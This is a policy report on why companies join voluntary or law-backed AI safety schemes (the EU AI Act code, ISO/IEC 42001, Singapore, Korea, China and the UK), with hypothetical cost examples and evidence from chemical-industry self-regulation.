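The simplest explanation is that companies wanted to join. Zuckerberg drafted the accord, which makes it unlikely that the government forced it on Meta. A run of embarrassing incidents had also damaged trust in all the signatories, and a joint promise was an easy way to respond. That ease would explain the high uptake without any pressure. It would also suggest that uptake would fall if the promises became harder to keep, for instance if an auditor could delay a release.

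Companies may also have joined because they feared a law. The 2023 commitments were explicitly meant to last only until regulation arrived, and the accord mentions that it may one day make sense to turn its measures into law. But the theory of regulatory threats predicts that a weak threat produces weak promises, and the federal threat was weak in September 2026 because Trump opposed new rules and Congress was deadlocked. Consistent with the theory, the companies' promises carried no penalties and, at first, no dates. Illinois's audit requirement may have mattered more, because a company that hires an auditor now is partly bringing forward a cost it expects to pay anyway.

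Pressure is the most convincing explanation for why companies joined the early-access framework. The federal government buys AI, and it can also restrict who may use a model, as Anthropic found in June. If letting officials review a model would cost Tern $3 million in delay and bring it no new customers, Tern would refuse. But if refusing carried even a 10% chance of losing government business worth $50 million in profit, the expected loss would be $5 million, and Tern would volunteer even if no law penalised refusal. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 while saying publicly that it did not want them to become normal, which fits pressure better than free choice.

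This kind of pressure works quickly and can persuade companies to join when a certificate alone could not. But it works best on companies that could lose government contracts or foreign customers, which are not always the ones with the most dangerous models. It also depends on who is in office. An administration could let the arrangement lapse without repealing anything if it lost interest, or ask companies for something unrelated to safety if it wanted a favour.

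Microsoft and Amazon, which both turned down the accord in front of the president, could help distinguish these explanations. If their federal contracts and next models go ahead as normal, the accord was voluntary in practice, even if the June framework no longer is. That would only slightly reassure a smaller developer, because the government relies heavily on both companies' cloud services and would find it hard to punish them. Microsoft had also agreed to CAISI testing in May, so officials had less reason to see its refusal as a rejection of all oversight.

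## What happens when a voluntary code rests on a binding law?

Microsoft and Amazon took on no new duties when they declined the White House accord. Under the European Union's AI Act, however, a developer may ignore the official code of practice but must still meet the legal duties that the code helps companies fulfil. The Act takes a similar approach to AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, with optional technical standards that support compulsory requirements.

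### What the code offers

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

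The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote, came out three weeks before those duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by another method. A company that doesn't sign must, according to the Commission's *Article 53*, "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

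Signing a code of practice gives less protection than following an official European standard, which brings a presumption of conformity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states that codes of practice do not grant that presumption.

Signing doesn't lead to a certificate either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Act does not require third-party evaluation of models. The code's safety chapter asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators, but it excuses them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and find nobody qualified.

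### Why signing can be cheaper than refusing

Tern, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, would compare joining a purely voluntary scheme with doing nothing. The AI Act makes doing nothing illegal, so Tern instead compares two ways of complying.

Suppose meeting the Act's requirements costs Tern €5 million a year. The code adds €1 million of work that Tern thinks the law doesn't require, and proving compliance through the code costs €0.5 million. Proving compliance by its own method would cost Tern €2 million, plus €0.75 million in expected fines because the Commission might reject the method. Signing therefore costs €6.5 million and refusing costs €7.75 million, so Tern signs. Without the law, signing would still cost €6.5 million, but refusing would cost nothing.

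The choice reverses if the code's extra demands cost more than €2.25 million. A binding law can therefore make an optional code attractive, but only if the code stays fairly close to what the law requires.

The law also needs a penalty that companies take seriously. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a model provider as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company of Anthropic's size, 3% is about $2 billion, far above the Illinois maximum of $3 million for a single violation.

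### Who signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code:

- **Large American developers and cloud companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed at all, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, confirmed in July. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

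Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained the refusal in a LinkedIn post in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI announced its decision on X the same month. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach.

Both explanations fit the calculation above, in which a company refuses when the code requires too much beyond the law. A company that simply disliked the law would also give these explanations. Either way, the refusals have limited legal effect, because Meta must still meet every duty in the Act that applies to its models, and xAI must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

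The list of signatories has become shorter since the code opened. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission doesn't explain the drop, but it warns that some new signatures may take time to appear, so the drop may not mean that companies have stopped supporting the code.

### The first months of enforcement

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

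The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

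The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions. The Commission has not named these developers. Either many developers have not signed the code, or some signatories had not done what the law already required, or both. Outsiders cannot tell from a list of signatories which companies comply.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission did not send safety questions to every leading developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. If those developers were the signatories, signing has already brought a practical benefit, but Virkkunen did not say whether they were.

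Refusing to sign the code may also make less difference than it seems. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who has represented model developers before the office, reads the requests as showing that it expected developers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act does not require developers to follow those chapters. But if the office measures every developer against them anyway, Meta has avoided little of the code's content by refusing to sign.

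The AI Office has a practical reason to want companies to follow one document, since it can check 20 companies against it much faster than it can assess 20 different methods. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 people if the 2027 budget allows. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

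*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. If developers conclude that the Commission will rarely investigate, the expected fine falls and so does the advantage of signing.

### Which high-risk systems need an outside check?

The Act also sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring, education, credit or policing. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

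A company can meet these requirements by following a harmonised standard, which gives it a presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and following them is optional.

Some companies must also involve a "notified body", an outside certifier that a national authority has designated and reported to the European Commission. The table combines the rules in the Commission's *Article 43* with the 2026 amendments.

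| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit | The company itself |
| Biometrics, where the company fully applies the harmonised standards | The company itself or a notified body, as the company chooses |
| Biometrics, where the standards are missing or the company applies only part of them | A notified body |
| AI safety component in a regulated product | Whoever the product's own law requires; self-assessment, where allowed, only if the company's standards also cover all the AI requirements |

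For most of the listed uses, the law requires no outside check before a system goes on sale, even though it is compulsory and carries large fines. A hiring system that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants could reach the market with only its developer's own assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses later, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

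Tern's hospital triage tool, from the earlier lawsuit example, would probably be both a listed use and a medical device. If so, the company must follow the medical device procedure under the amended Act, which requires an outside certifier for most diagnostic software.

### One company, two routes

Biometrics offers the clearest comparison of the routes because a company may be able to choose between them. Suppose a company called Tern sells shops a camera system that guesses customers' emotions from their faces.

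If Tern assesses its own system, it follows the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. It then declares that the system conforms, without needing anyone outside Tern to agree.

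The outside route, which the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out, is much more demanding:

1. Tern applies to one notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another.
2. The notified body reviews Tern's quality management system and the documentation for the product. Where necessary, it gets full access to the data Tern used for training and testing.
3. If Tern's tests are unconvincing, the notified body runs its own. As a last resort it can examine the trained model itself.
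4. It issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. If the training data fails the requirements, Tern must retrain the system before it applies again.
5. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits, and Tern must report any change that could affect compliance.

The declaration in the first step stops a company from approaching several certifiers at once and keeping the best answer. A company that failed one certifier's review could presumably still change something and try another.

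When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that verifying an average high-risk system would cost between €3,000 and €7,500. That looks low for a review that can include new tests and access to all the training data. The invented figures below show where the difference between the routes might come from over three years.

| Cost to Tern | Self-assessment | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
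| Quality system and documentation | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| First assessment | €20,000 | €80,000 |
| Periodic audits | None | €60,000 |
| Profit lost while waiting | None | €200,000 |
| **Total** | **€320,000** | **€640,000** |

Tern has to meet the same requirements on both routes, so its largest cost is the same. Most of the difference between the routes comes from delay, so a shortage of notified bodies could matter more to companies than the fees. Medical device makers have already experienced such a shortage.

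Tern can assess itself only if it fully applies the harmonised standards. Even if applying them cost an extra €150,000, Tern would save €170,000 overall, so it has a strong reason to adopt standards that are formally optional. A developer of hiring software has a weaker reason, because it can assess itself with or without the standards and gains only the presumption of conformity by applying them.

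### Late standards, postponed duties

Tern could not use that cheaper route today, because the standards are not ready. The first European standard designed to support the AI Act appeared in July 2026, and it covers only how providers of high-risk systems organise and document quality control. CEPA reported that the Commission still had to formally recognise the standard before it could bring a presumption of conformity. CEPA also noted that the standard isn't interchangeable with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard under which several AI companies are certified.

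Most national governments were late too. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single contact points, but only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The EU responded by postponing the high-risk duties. The July 2026 regulation, which blames both delays, set these final dates:

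| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the dates for the general-purpose model duties did not change. The Code of Practice was ready when those duties began, but the standards for high-risk systems were not. A law that relies on an optional method can temporarily lose force if nobody finishes the method. That gives companies that dislike the duty a reason to let the drafting run late, although nothing in the regulation suggests that any of them did.

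The Commission first proposed making the delay depend on whether the standards and assessment bodies were ready, according to Lawfare. The final law has fixed dates, so another late standard would not automatically delay the duties again. All biometrics companies would then need a notified body, and there might not be enough of these bodies. As a stopgap, certifiers that already assess regulated products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

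The delay also creates an incentive to sell early. A high-risk system on the market before its deadline is generally exempt from the new requirements until its design changes significantly, and so are later units of the same type and model. If Tern sold its first camera system on 1 December 2027, it could keep selling identical ones for years without a conformity assessment, while a rival that launched two days later would need one. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

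### Did the law make companies sign?

The EU has also used non-binding pledges. Under its AI Pact, companies promised to start preparing for the AI Act before its duties applied. The core pledges were to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to count as high-risk and teach staff about AI. More than 100 companies had signed by September 2024, when the Commission published the first list of signatories.

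That is about four times the number that first signed the Code of Practice, but the totals aren't comparable because banks, telephone companies and manufacturers could join the Pact, while the code is only for developers of general-purpose models. A separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which also rests on binding duties, started with more than 180 signatories, partly because those duties apply to far more organisations.

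Following the same developers across several schemes gives a fairer comparison. The next table adds the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which are international promises with no legal force.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | AI Pact, first list | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
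| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Safety chapter only |
| **Signed in full** | **8 of 8** | **4 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

Of the eight companies, 75% signed the code backed by the binding law, or more if xAI's partial signature counts, compared with 50% for the Pact and 100% for the Seoul commitments. With so few companies and no control group, these differences cannot show whether the law raised or lowered uptake. The schemes also had different requirements. The Seoul commitments did not cover copyright, one of xAI's main complaints, and much of the Pact concerned high-risk systems, which may have mattered less to a company that mainly built models.

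Meta and xAI signed the White House accord but were less willing to accept the other government's scheme, which is backed by law. Amazon and Microsoft preferred the law-backed scheme and did not sign the accord. A scheme's demands and the government behind it may affect uptake as much as whether there is a law.

The binding law has a clearer effect on the companies that refuse to sign. Meta avoided the AI Pact's pledges by turning it down, but when it turned down the code it still had to comply with the Act, and the Commission can now investigate and fine it. For catastrophic risks, holding companies that refuse to these legal requirements is probably worth more than getting one or two more to sign.

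High-risk systems could provide a better test after December 2027. If the standards are ready by then, adopting them will let biometrics companies avoid a compulsory outside assessment, while companies that sell hiring or credit systems will gain only a presumption of conformity. If far more biometrics companies adopt the standards in full, avoiding an outside assessment is probably a major reason companies choose an optional method. Researchers would need to survey both groups, because companies that assess themselves need no certificate that outsiders could count.

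## How many companies hold the AI certificates that already exist?

Certificates should be easier to count than self-assessments, because an outside body issues and records each one. The obvious source is the ISO Survey, an annual count of valid certificates for management standards. However, the 16 standards in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) don't include ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Low numbers can't explain the omission, because one of the listed standards has only 26 certificates.

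The survey found 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and almost 1.5 million for ISO 9001, on quality management. ISO/IEC 42001 only came out in December 2023, so it probably has far fewer certificates than either.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks how a company manages AI, not how well its products work. If Tern, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, wanted a certificate covering its hospital triage tool, the auditor could pick a hospital's complaint about a bad ranking and trace it through Tern's records to see who was responsible and what they did.

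ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, decide which certifiers are competent. UKAS accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in January 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had already announced an accredited certificate in November 2024, so an accreditation body in another country must have approved a certifier before UKAS did. A complete count of certificates would therefore have to combine records from several countries.

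A total would also hide large differences in scope, because a certificate for a few of a large company's services would count the same as one for everything a small start-up does. The certificate that AWS announced covered four services: Bedrock, for building applications on AI models; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings.

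Without a total count, the best evidence is a list of well-known holders. CEPA named six in 2026: AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. At least five of the eight leading developers compared in the previous section therefore have a certificate for some part of their business, which is high uptake for a scheme whose main reward is reassuring corporate customers.

Uptake looks very different when measured against every company that uses AI, which is also reasonable because the standard is meant for users as well as developers. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an article from Estonia's standards body, EVS, reports that 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, or 200,000 out of every million. If, hypothetically, 2,000 of those 200,000 held a certificate, uptake would be 1%.

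Many holders are not AI developers. IQ-EQ (2025), which provides services to investment funds, announced its certificate in December 2025, and KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own in August 2026. KPMG Canada said it could now share practical experience with clients facing the same questions, so a consultancy may gain something from certification that a developer would not. If consultancies and fund administrators account for most new certificates, the total could rise quickly without reducing the risk from the most capable models.

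### Singapore's tests without certificates

Singapore's government has concentrated on testing individual AI applications. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, began a pilot that matched companies using generative AI with specialist testers. According to the OECD, the pilot had paired 17 companies with 16 testers by May, and an ongoing version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July. The total had reached 30 applications from 14 sectors by the first half of 2026, according to *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026). If each company in the pilot tested one application, only 13 more were added in the following year.

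Participants in Singapore's AI sandbox get test results, not a certificate. The government offers them introductions to testers, a free guide to common risks, and software for running the tests. In exchange, it gets case studies, which it uses to work out what a future testing standard should contain. IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* quotes an organiser as saying the sandbox aims to make companies less hesitant to adopt generative AI, inform technical standards and help a market for AI testing grow.

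Thirty applications is a reasonable number for those purposes, but a poor guide to how many companies would seek a certificate. There is also no good denominator for calculating uptake, because there is no obvious way to count Singapore's generative AI applications and the organisers deliberately made the programme international.

The foundation planned to launch its next programme, the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, in the third quarter of 2026. Firms that can show technical skill in testing AI get official recognition and a chance to meet customers, but their accreditation does not certify any AI application. Unlike Singapore's cybersecurity labels for devices, neither programme puts a mark on a product for buyers to look for.

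### South Korea's preference for certified AI

South Korea has written voluntary certification into law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act emphasizes "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain areas. These areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear sites, transport, hiring, lending and student assessment, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

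Under Korea's AI Act, providers of such systems should "endeavour" to have them inspected and certified in advance, and users should give priority to systems that have been. ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* points out that the Act does not require anyone to use certified systems. A Korean hospital, for example, could still buy an uncertified triage tool.

Korea's science ministry plans to encourage voluntary certification by offering companies consulting and financial support, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. The funding may be limited. 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, less than 0.5% of the more than 6 trillion won it plans to spend on AI performance and infrastructure.

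Public contracts could be a stronger incentive. In November 2026 the Korean newspaper Edaily reported that the Korea National Oil Corporation and the National Cancer Center had begun asking companies bidding for AI contracts to check for bias, show that their models' decisions could be explained and assess the risk of data leaks. A bidder might meet these conditions without a certificate, but having one could make it easier. Under a separate change to the law in July, public bodies must give AI products priority consideration. If that also applies to uncertified products, it rewards companies more for selling AI than for having it checked.

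The main certificate so far is the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT), from the Telecommunications Technology Association. Yun (2026), in *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’*, describes it as a private, self-regulatory scheme. In July the telecoms company KT obtained one for a language model it sells to businesses. KT had already obtained one for an earlier model in the same series. The association has also given its first certificate for AI governance to the Gyeonggi provincial government. According to DigitalToday, the assessors looked at decision-making, use of data, organisational culture, legal compliance and risk management.

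KT's certificate covers a model and Gyeonggi's covers the way a province runs its AI, so a combined count would not mean much. A proper measure of uptake would be the share of high-impact systems that have a certificate. That may be hard to calculate even with a full list of certificates, because Edaily reported six months after the law took effect that companies were still concerned about how to tell which systems were high-impact.

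### China's compulsory register

China has much better numbers because registration is a legal duty. The duty applies to generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains. The steps depend on whose model the company uses:

1. A company that offers its own model to the public files it through the local office of the internet regulator. The national regulator completes the filing and publishes it.
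2. A company whose application simply calls a model that is already on file registers the application with the local office.
3. In both cases, the company must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number once the product is live.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that companies must also file the underlying algorithm with the national regulator. GMT8 Press reports in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) that officials in Beijing have cut the average filing time there to two months by giving companies individual guidance. By the end of February, companies in Beijing had filed 216 models, about 27% of the national total.

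The totals below come from the regulator. Cui (2025) reports the totals for 2023 and 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025. The June figures are from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the most recent are from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

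| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | — |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Registrations more than doubled over the same ten months. Either there are more services or a larger share of them are complying, and the totals aren't enough to tell which.

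To separate the two, researchers would need to know how many services should be on the register. Comparing the register with the number of new AI companies probably makes compliance look much worse than it is, because many of those companies may never offer a service to the public. *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*, from MLex, reports that 55,000 generative AI companies started up in China in that period. The register gained 403 entries in the same six months, less than one for every hundred new companies.

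Enforcement figures can also be used to estimate how many products are missing from the register. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the first phase of a government clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. It does not say how many of them had failed to register. At the end of June the register had 1,586 entries of both types. If none of the 14,000 products had failed to register, the register could have been complete. If a tenth had, it covered about 53% of eligible products, and if all had, about 10%.

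Coverage is probably better when measured by users. The 302 services on file at the end of 2024 had more than 600 million registered users in total, though some people may have signed up for several. The list includes well-known services such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, so the missing services are likely to be small.

A filing number shows only that the regulator accepted the filing. Users cannot use it to judge whether DeepSeek's model is safer than Baidu's, or whether either could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The filing requirement is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk because it depends on whether a service can influence the public. A company that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally would apparently have no reason to file.

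### Britain's reliance on voluntary checks

Britain has no compulsory register like China's and no state AI certificate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out Britain's approach to outside checks, which the government calls "assurance", in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The department considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use or accrediting the firms they work for. According to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, the department chose to begin with the professionals, alongside voluntary standards, and left the other two options for later.

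A year later, the government had a consortium working on this, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The roadmap also promised a skills framework, a study of how much information companies give their assessors and a fund for new assurance methods. None of these would count the AI systems that have been checked, and a register of certified professionals would show only how many people were qualified to check them.

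The rewards for British companies come mostly from the market. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes investors asking for evidence of assurance, insurers taking it into account and buyers starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade association with a leading role in the consortium, so it has an interest in demand appearing strong, and it gives no figures for these trends.

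Ministers have become less sure that voluntary checks will be enough. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume" the existing rules would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The following month the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The addition would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies based anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

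A dedicated AI law still looks distant. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that common international principles should come first. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027 that would include independent evaluation of AI risks. The government has no timetable for a UK bill. According to the theory of regulatory threats, such an uncertain law gives companies little extra reason to volunteer. The proposed inspection powers could matter sooner, although a company that expects government inspectors might decide it doesn't also need a private certifier.

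### Comparing the counts

China's count of 1,245 filings and Singapore's count of 30 tests measure very different things, so the larger number is not evidence of safer AI. Even within one scheme, the total can barely change when one of the most important companies leaves. Suppose 100 companies hold a certificate, but only five build models that could help with a cyberattack. If one of those five leaves, the total falls by 1%, but a fifth of the riskiest companies no longer have an outside check.

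The table gives the most recent figure for each scheme. A dash means that there is no reliable figure.

| Scheme | Compulsory? | Main reward | Latest count | Suitable denominator | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Reassures corporate customers | Six large technology companies named in 2026; no worldwide total | Eight leading AI developers | At least five of eight, for part of their business |
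| Singapore's assurance sandbox | No | Help with testing; no certificate | 30 applications, first half of 2026 | — | — |
| South Korea's CAT certificate | No | Possible subsidy and an advantage in public contracts | — | High-impact AI systems, number unknown | — |
| China's filing and registration | Yes | Permission to offer the service legally | 1,245 services and 955 applications, 31 October 2026 | Public services that could influence opinion, number unknown | — |
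| UK AI assurance | No | Interest from investors, insurers and buyers | — | — | — |

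## Do voluntary safety programmes in hazardous industries attract the safer firms?

Safer firms do not reliably join voluntary safety programmes first, judging by some older industries that have run them for decades. The American chemical industry's programme attracted the heavier polluters, while a federal programme for workplaces admits only sites that already have good records. In nuclear power, every operator joined. AI certification schemes are too new to show whether they make companies safer or attract companies that were already safer, and even a complete list of certified companies would not settle the question.

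### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash, who compared trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes have emerged only in industries that people consider unsafe or unable to control themselves. The main chemical trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

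King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that, during the programme's first decade, its code listed more than 100 management practices but set no level of safety. It included "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive, with no outside check required. The association could expel a company that ignored the code, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

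King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996, using data on about 1,500 firms and 3,606 plants. Roughly one firm in ten belonged, but members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox took the emissions figures from a federal register to which plants must report their toxic releases. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products.

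Members were larger and better known than other firms, and a bigger share of their business was in chemicals. They also polluted more, both in total and relative to plants of the same size and type. That looks like adverse selection, since a firm with a poor record has more to gain from the respectability of membership. But a heavy polluter might also join because it has the most to learn from its peers. If learning were the main motive, members should have improved faster after they joined.

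Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 mainly non-members sped up their reductions, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed campaigners' attention towards companies outside it, in which case it did some good without changing its members.

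### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Selection bias arises when the firms that join a programme differ from the others in ways that also affect the outcome. Suppose a programme has no effect. If its members run old plants and cut pollution by 10%, while non-members run newer plants and cut it by 20%, a simple comparison would make the programme look harmful. If the members had instead ordered cleaner equipment before joining and cut pollution by 30%, the same comparison would make the programme look effective.

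King and Lenox first adjusted for firm size, fame, sector and past emissions, but they could only adjust for differences they could measure. So they also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between firms, such as an awkward site, but it relies on the few firms that changed status, and membership only grew from 130 to 160 firms in six years. In this test, the members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore have better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

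Their data had another weakness. Plants had to report how much their output had changed each year, so that researchers could tell whether a plant had become cleaner or was only producing less. In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form. They used the number of employees instead, which is also an imperfect measure.

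The researchers dealt with selection by using an instrument, a pressure that makes a firm more likely to join but has no direct effect on the plant under study. In their example, Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Membership covers all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants whose owners faced such pressure elsewhere pollute more than similar plants whose owners didn't, membership is a likely cause. The method fails if the pressure affects the Louisiana plant in some other way. For instance, if Dow moved its dirtiest production there from New Jersey, the researchers would wrongly blame Responsible Care for the extra pollution.

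### More pollution, fewer accidents

The published version is Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*. In a separate study of accidents, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used regulators' pressure over pollution as the instrument. They also tried matching, which pairs each member's plant with a non-member's plant that looked equally likely to be in the programme.

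| | Pollution study | Accident study |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 3,278 | 2,963 |
| Firms | 1,759 | 1,867 |
| Years | 1988–2001 | 1988–2001 |
| Effect of membership, using instruments | 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution | 69.3% fewer accidents (2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants) |
| Second estimate | 15.1% higher pollution intensity | 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, using matching |

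Plants in the pollution study were cutting emissions by about 4% a year on average, so an extra 15.9% offsets nearly four years of reductions. The size of the increase is uncertain because the working paper found one only in some of its calculations. Neither version found that joining made members' plants cleaner on average.

The accident results are more encouraging, though the larger estimate is more than four times the smaller one. Matching can miss unrecorded differences. The instrument is valid only if pressure over pollution does not itself prevent accidents, but a firm that regulators watch closely might well overhaul its safety procedures too. Even using the smaller estimate, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the savings at $180 million a year.

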